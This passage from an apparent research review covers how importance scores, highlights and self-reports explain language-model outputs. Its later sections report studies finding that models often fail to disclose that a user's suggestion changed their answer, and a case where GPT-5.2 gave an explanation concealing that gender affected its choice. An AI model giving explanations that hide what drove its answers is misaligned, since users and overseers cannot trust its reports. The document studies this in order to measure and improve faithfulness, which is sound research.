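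*Self-AMPLIFY* (2024) applies the idea without the proxy, using small language models that generate hints from their own scores. It computes the scores with Kernel SHAP or DeepLift, a method that works backwards through the network. It can also prompt the model to name the most important words or to write out its reasoning for a given answer. Prompting for the words is a useful control for the computed scores because it produces the same kind of hint without attribution.

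Comparing AMPLIFY with an ordinary prompt can't show whether the scores themselves help, because AMPLIFY changes both the choice of examples and the hints. Examples chosen to correct mistakes may help without any hints. To isolate the effect of the scores, one would keep the examples and labels fixed and replace the highlighted words with random ones from the same text. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would be coming from the examples or the format of the hints.

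### Strengthening a word the model overlooked

The earlier analysis of benchmark errors often attributed them to an instruction that had too little weight, but it didn't test whether more weight would fix them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems. In one problem, 20% of 20 dance students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, didn't account for the word "remaining" and took 25% of all 20 students, which gave 55% for hip-hop. When Zhang and colleagues increased the attention to "remaining", the model took 25% of 16 and got the correct answer, 60%.

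They repeated this with 50 problems that the model had got wrong by misreading or overlooking a word, and 45 of the answers became correct without any change to the text. This supports the idea that putting more weight on a neglected word can fix an error. But Zhang and colleagues chose the words by hand, knowing that the answers were wrong, and didn't use importance scores. They also don't report what happens when one boosts a random word or just runs the model again. Running it again might fix some of the errors if its answers vary.

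Automating the choice would be difficult. An overlooked word should have a low score, but so should the many words the model is right to ignore. Picking out "remaining" from them requires understanding the problem well enough to see that the word changes the calculation.

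## Studies of whether the scores help people and other models judge an answer

A person reading the scores might have the understanding that an automatic rule lacks. For example, someone checking the dance problem could see a low score on "remaining" and realise that the word should matter. Researchers could test this by having one group judge answers with the scores and another judge the same answers without them, then counting how many right answers each group accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects. Most studies instead ask people what they think of the explanations.

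### What people prefer

Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company. The participants read news articles with summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model. Colours in each article showed the importance scores. Participants compared two coloured versions at a time and chose which seemed to better explain how the model had written the summary and which they preferred.

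In one comparison, some scores used DistilBART's own log-probabilities as the target, while others used BERTScore, the closest text-only substitute. With C-LIME, 55% of participants thought the BERTScore version explained the model better, and 35% chose the log-probability version. With L-SHAP, the split was 60% to 34%. More than 60% preferred the BERTScore version in both cases.

Yet removal tests had led the same team to recommend log-probabilities. The team suggests that, in some cases, users may lose nothing if they have only a model's text. The survey is weak evidence for this, because participants couldn't see what the model responded to and so voted for the colours that looked right to them.

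Another comparison included PartitionSHAP, which gives one score to a whole cluster of tokens. On the same model and dataset, C-LIME and L-SHAP each scored 14.7 on the removal test, where higher means more faithful, and PartitionSHAP scored 10.7. Yet participants rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP but not significantly above PartitionSHAP. Their ratings therefore didn't follow the removal test, although the paper describes the two as broadly in agreement. The team also chose examples without obvious errors, so the survey can't show whether the colours help people catch mistakes.

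In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed 37 people about FeatureSHAP, a method for programming tasks that computes Shapley values for whole requirements or blocks of code instead of tokens. The participants were software engineers, doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty from the team's academic network. Each rated six explanations of GPT-4.1-nano's output, three for generated code and three for descriptions of existing code. The questions covered whether the scores reflected each part's true influence and were useful.

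Participants in Vitale and colleagues' survey found FeatureSHAP's scores meaningful and felt that the explanations helped them assess the model's output. But they rated only FeatureSHAP's explanations, so the survey doesn't show whether they would have rated random highlights as highly. The researchers also chose not to check whether the outputs were correct, so the explanations could be raising people's confidence in faulty code as much as in working code, which would do harm.

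Correctness matters when developers apply the paper's advice, because the model may have ignored a requirement that scores near zero or may not have needed it. Developers can tell which only by checking the code.

### Judging bias from the scores

The hate speech study by Wang and colleagues includes a small experiment that compares people's judgements with measured bias. Six annotators worked on 48 comments that mention race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. They first decided whether each comment was toxic, then saw highlights from several scoring methods. For each method, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy the highlights were to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The table gives the correlation between these bias ratings and individual unfairness, the swap-based measure from the main study.

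| Scores shown | Correlation with measured bias | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect, sign dropped | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Removal effect | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input times gradient, length | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input times gradient, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The highlights that people found easiest to interpret hardly helped them recognise bias. The same scores did contain information about bias, with correlations of 0.49 for BERT and 0.32 for Qwen3-4B in the automatic test. People may have missed it because someone who sees the colours within a single comment has little sense of what a normal score is.

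Dropping the sign seems to have helped. The signed and unsigned versions of the removal effect highlight the same words equally strongly, but people judged bias somewhat better without colours showing direction. Four of the six annotators also said unsigned scores helped them more.

These figures are uncertain. With 48 comments, an observed correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value between about 0.17 and 0.64. The annotators did not rate bias before seeing the highlights, so some of the correlation may come from the wording of the comments. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a promising start that needs further work.

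### Faster checking and more trust in wrong answers

The best evidence about correctness comes from highlights that models write themselves, rather than from computed scores. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), the model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then tags the places in its answer that use those facts. Software turns the tags into matching colours. The tags show which facts the model presented as important, but nobody measured whether those facts influenced the answer.

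Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes for each answer. Half of the 120 answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
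| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights were faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for the other group. Results varied widely within both groups. If the groups were about the same size, the 17-point difference on wrong answers is probably not due to chance, but the 6-point gain on right answers could easily be.

On these figures, the highlights improve overall accuracy if more than about 75% of the model's answers are right. Nguyen and colleagues note that models are right more often than wrong, and estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy over whole datasets.

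However, overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake people make. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Highlights would reduce the number of right answers people reject from about 191 to 140, but increase the number of wrong answers they accept from about 28 to 45. People would make fewer mistakes in total but accept 60% more errors, which is a worse outcome if a false alarm takes a minute of extra checking and an accepted error reaches a patient.

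Computed scores could have a similar effect. In the earlier example, where the model misread a sentence and answered "Melbourne", a hurried reader may see that the highlighted sentence is relevant and accept the answer, while a careful reader will find the mistake faster. Repeating the study by Nguyen and colleagues with importance scores in place of the model's tags would show which effect is larger.

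### Whether scores help a judge model

Language models can stand in for human readers in such tests. If an explanation conveys how a model behaves, an observer who has seen it should be better at predicting or recognising that model's output. Urban (2026) tested this with MExGen's scores in a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*.

The judge was Selene-1-Mini, a model with 8 billion parameters trained to evaluate text. It read three news articles with DistilBART's summaries, then a new article with five candidate summaries, and had to pick the one by DistilBART. Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5-XL each wrote one of the others, and humans wrote the remaining two, one of them for a different article. In the second phase, the three examples also listed the sentences or phrases with the highest scores for DistilBART's summary.

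| Setting | Guessing | No scores | Top two sentences | Top two phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five candidates | 20% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama's summaries shown as examples of what DistilBART doesn't write | 20% | 11.4% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama's summary left out | 25% | 32.2% | 34.6% | 33.4% |

(The first row covers 200 test articles, and the others cover 100 articles that Urban also used to develop the prompts.)

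The scores never raised accuracy by more than the variation between repeated runs, and in several settings accuracy fell. None of the differences in the first row is statistically significant, and the clearest drop is in the second row.

With five candidates, the judge picked Llama's summary more than 80% of the time. It seems to have chosen the most fluent summary instead of trying to identify DistilBART's. Scores can't help a judge that isn't doing the task, so the first row is little evidence of whether they're useful. The last row is a fairer test because the judge did better than guessing, but the scores still made almost no difference.

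Urban argues convincingly that importance scores describe which content a model used, while these models differed mainly in style. News articles put the main facts first, so all the summaries drew on the same opening sentences. In one example, the phrases with high scores appeared almost word for word in Llama's summary, while DistilBART had rephrased them. Such scores lead the judge to the wrong candidate even if they are faithful. It would be better to test the scores by asking the judge how DistilBART's summary changes when a sentence is removed from the article.

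### Asking the model what it relied on

A user can also ask a model which information it used, which takes no access to its internals and almost no extra computation. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, checked such reports against a removal test. In their main experiment, a user asks a factual question and suggests an answer, and the model must end its reply by naming any supplied information that the answer depends on. The team then ran the model four times without the suggestion and sorted the cases as follows:

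- The suggestion is influential if the model gives the suggested answer with it, and at most once in the four runs without it.
- It is non-influential if the model gives a different answer, or gives the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs anyway.

They set aside the cases in between. An omission means the model failed to name an influential suggestion, and a false attribution means it claimed to have relied on a non-influential one. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always or never names the suggestion gets 0.5. The table shows some of the results on 1,708 questions.

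| Model | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 32% | 10% | 0.79 |

GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven frontier models. Responses from most of them rarely mentioned that a suggestion had changed the answer, while GPT-5 mini's responses mentioned the suggestion almost as often when it had not changed the answer as when it had.

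CREDIT, the training method that produced the last row, uses the model's own replies. Zhou and colleagues measured the influence of the supplied information in each reply, replaced only the closing statement with a correct one, and fine-tuned the model on the result. On a smaller test set, this raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Shuffling the corrected statements between examples left Qwen3-8B at 0.50, so the gain did not come from learning the format. Teaching the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning but left the final answer at 0.50.

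These overall figures overstate how much the trained models learned. A rule that attributes an answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores 0.76 to 0.89 without any training, because models seldom give the suggested wrong answer on their own. The rule can't distinguish among answers that match the suggestion, so it always scores 0.5 on them. The three main trained models scored 0.69 to 0.82 on those answers, so they had learned something about dependence on the suggestion that a user couldn't see from the answer.

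The skill transferred only partly to other sources. A Qwen3-8B model trained on suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and other models' answers also improved from 0.68 to 0.79 when a user claimed to be an expert, but it hardly improved for notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone made the model's reports about search results worse, lowering balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.53.

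The study can't show whether self-reports are better than removal scores, because it uses removal to define the correct answer. It shows how closely a report matches a removal test that takes four extra runs for each piece of information. Its labels, like removal effects, can also miss the influence of information that appears more than once. Zhou and colleagues haven't tested whether people act on the reports. They warn that a user may take a report of no reliance as proof that the model didn't rely on the information, and for high-stakes uses they recommend also running the model without each piece of information.

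Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other language models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case that differed in one or two features. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

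normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, so the explanation removed a third of the errors. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%.

The two studies are compatible because they examine different influences on a model's answers. A model's explanation can correctly and usefully state that chest pain affects its diagnoses, yet omit that a user's hint changed its answer.

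Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had made the same decision. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. They interpret the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outside methods can't replicate. But most of the benefit came from what any capable model would write about the case. The comparison doesn't include importance scores, which come from measurements of the model itself. Giving the same predictors a score for each of the patient's features would test whether a model's own explanations have an advantage over those scores.

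In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Gender had affected the choice, but the explanation gave no sign of it.
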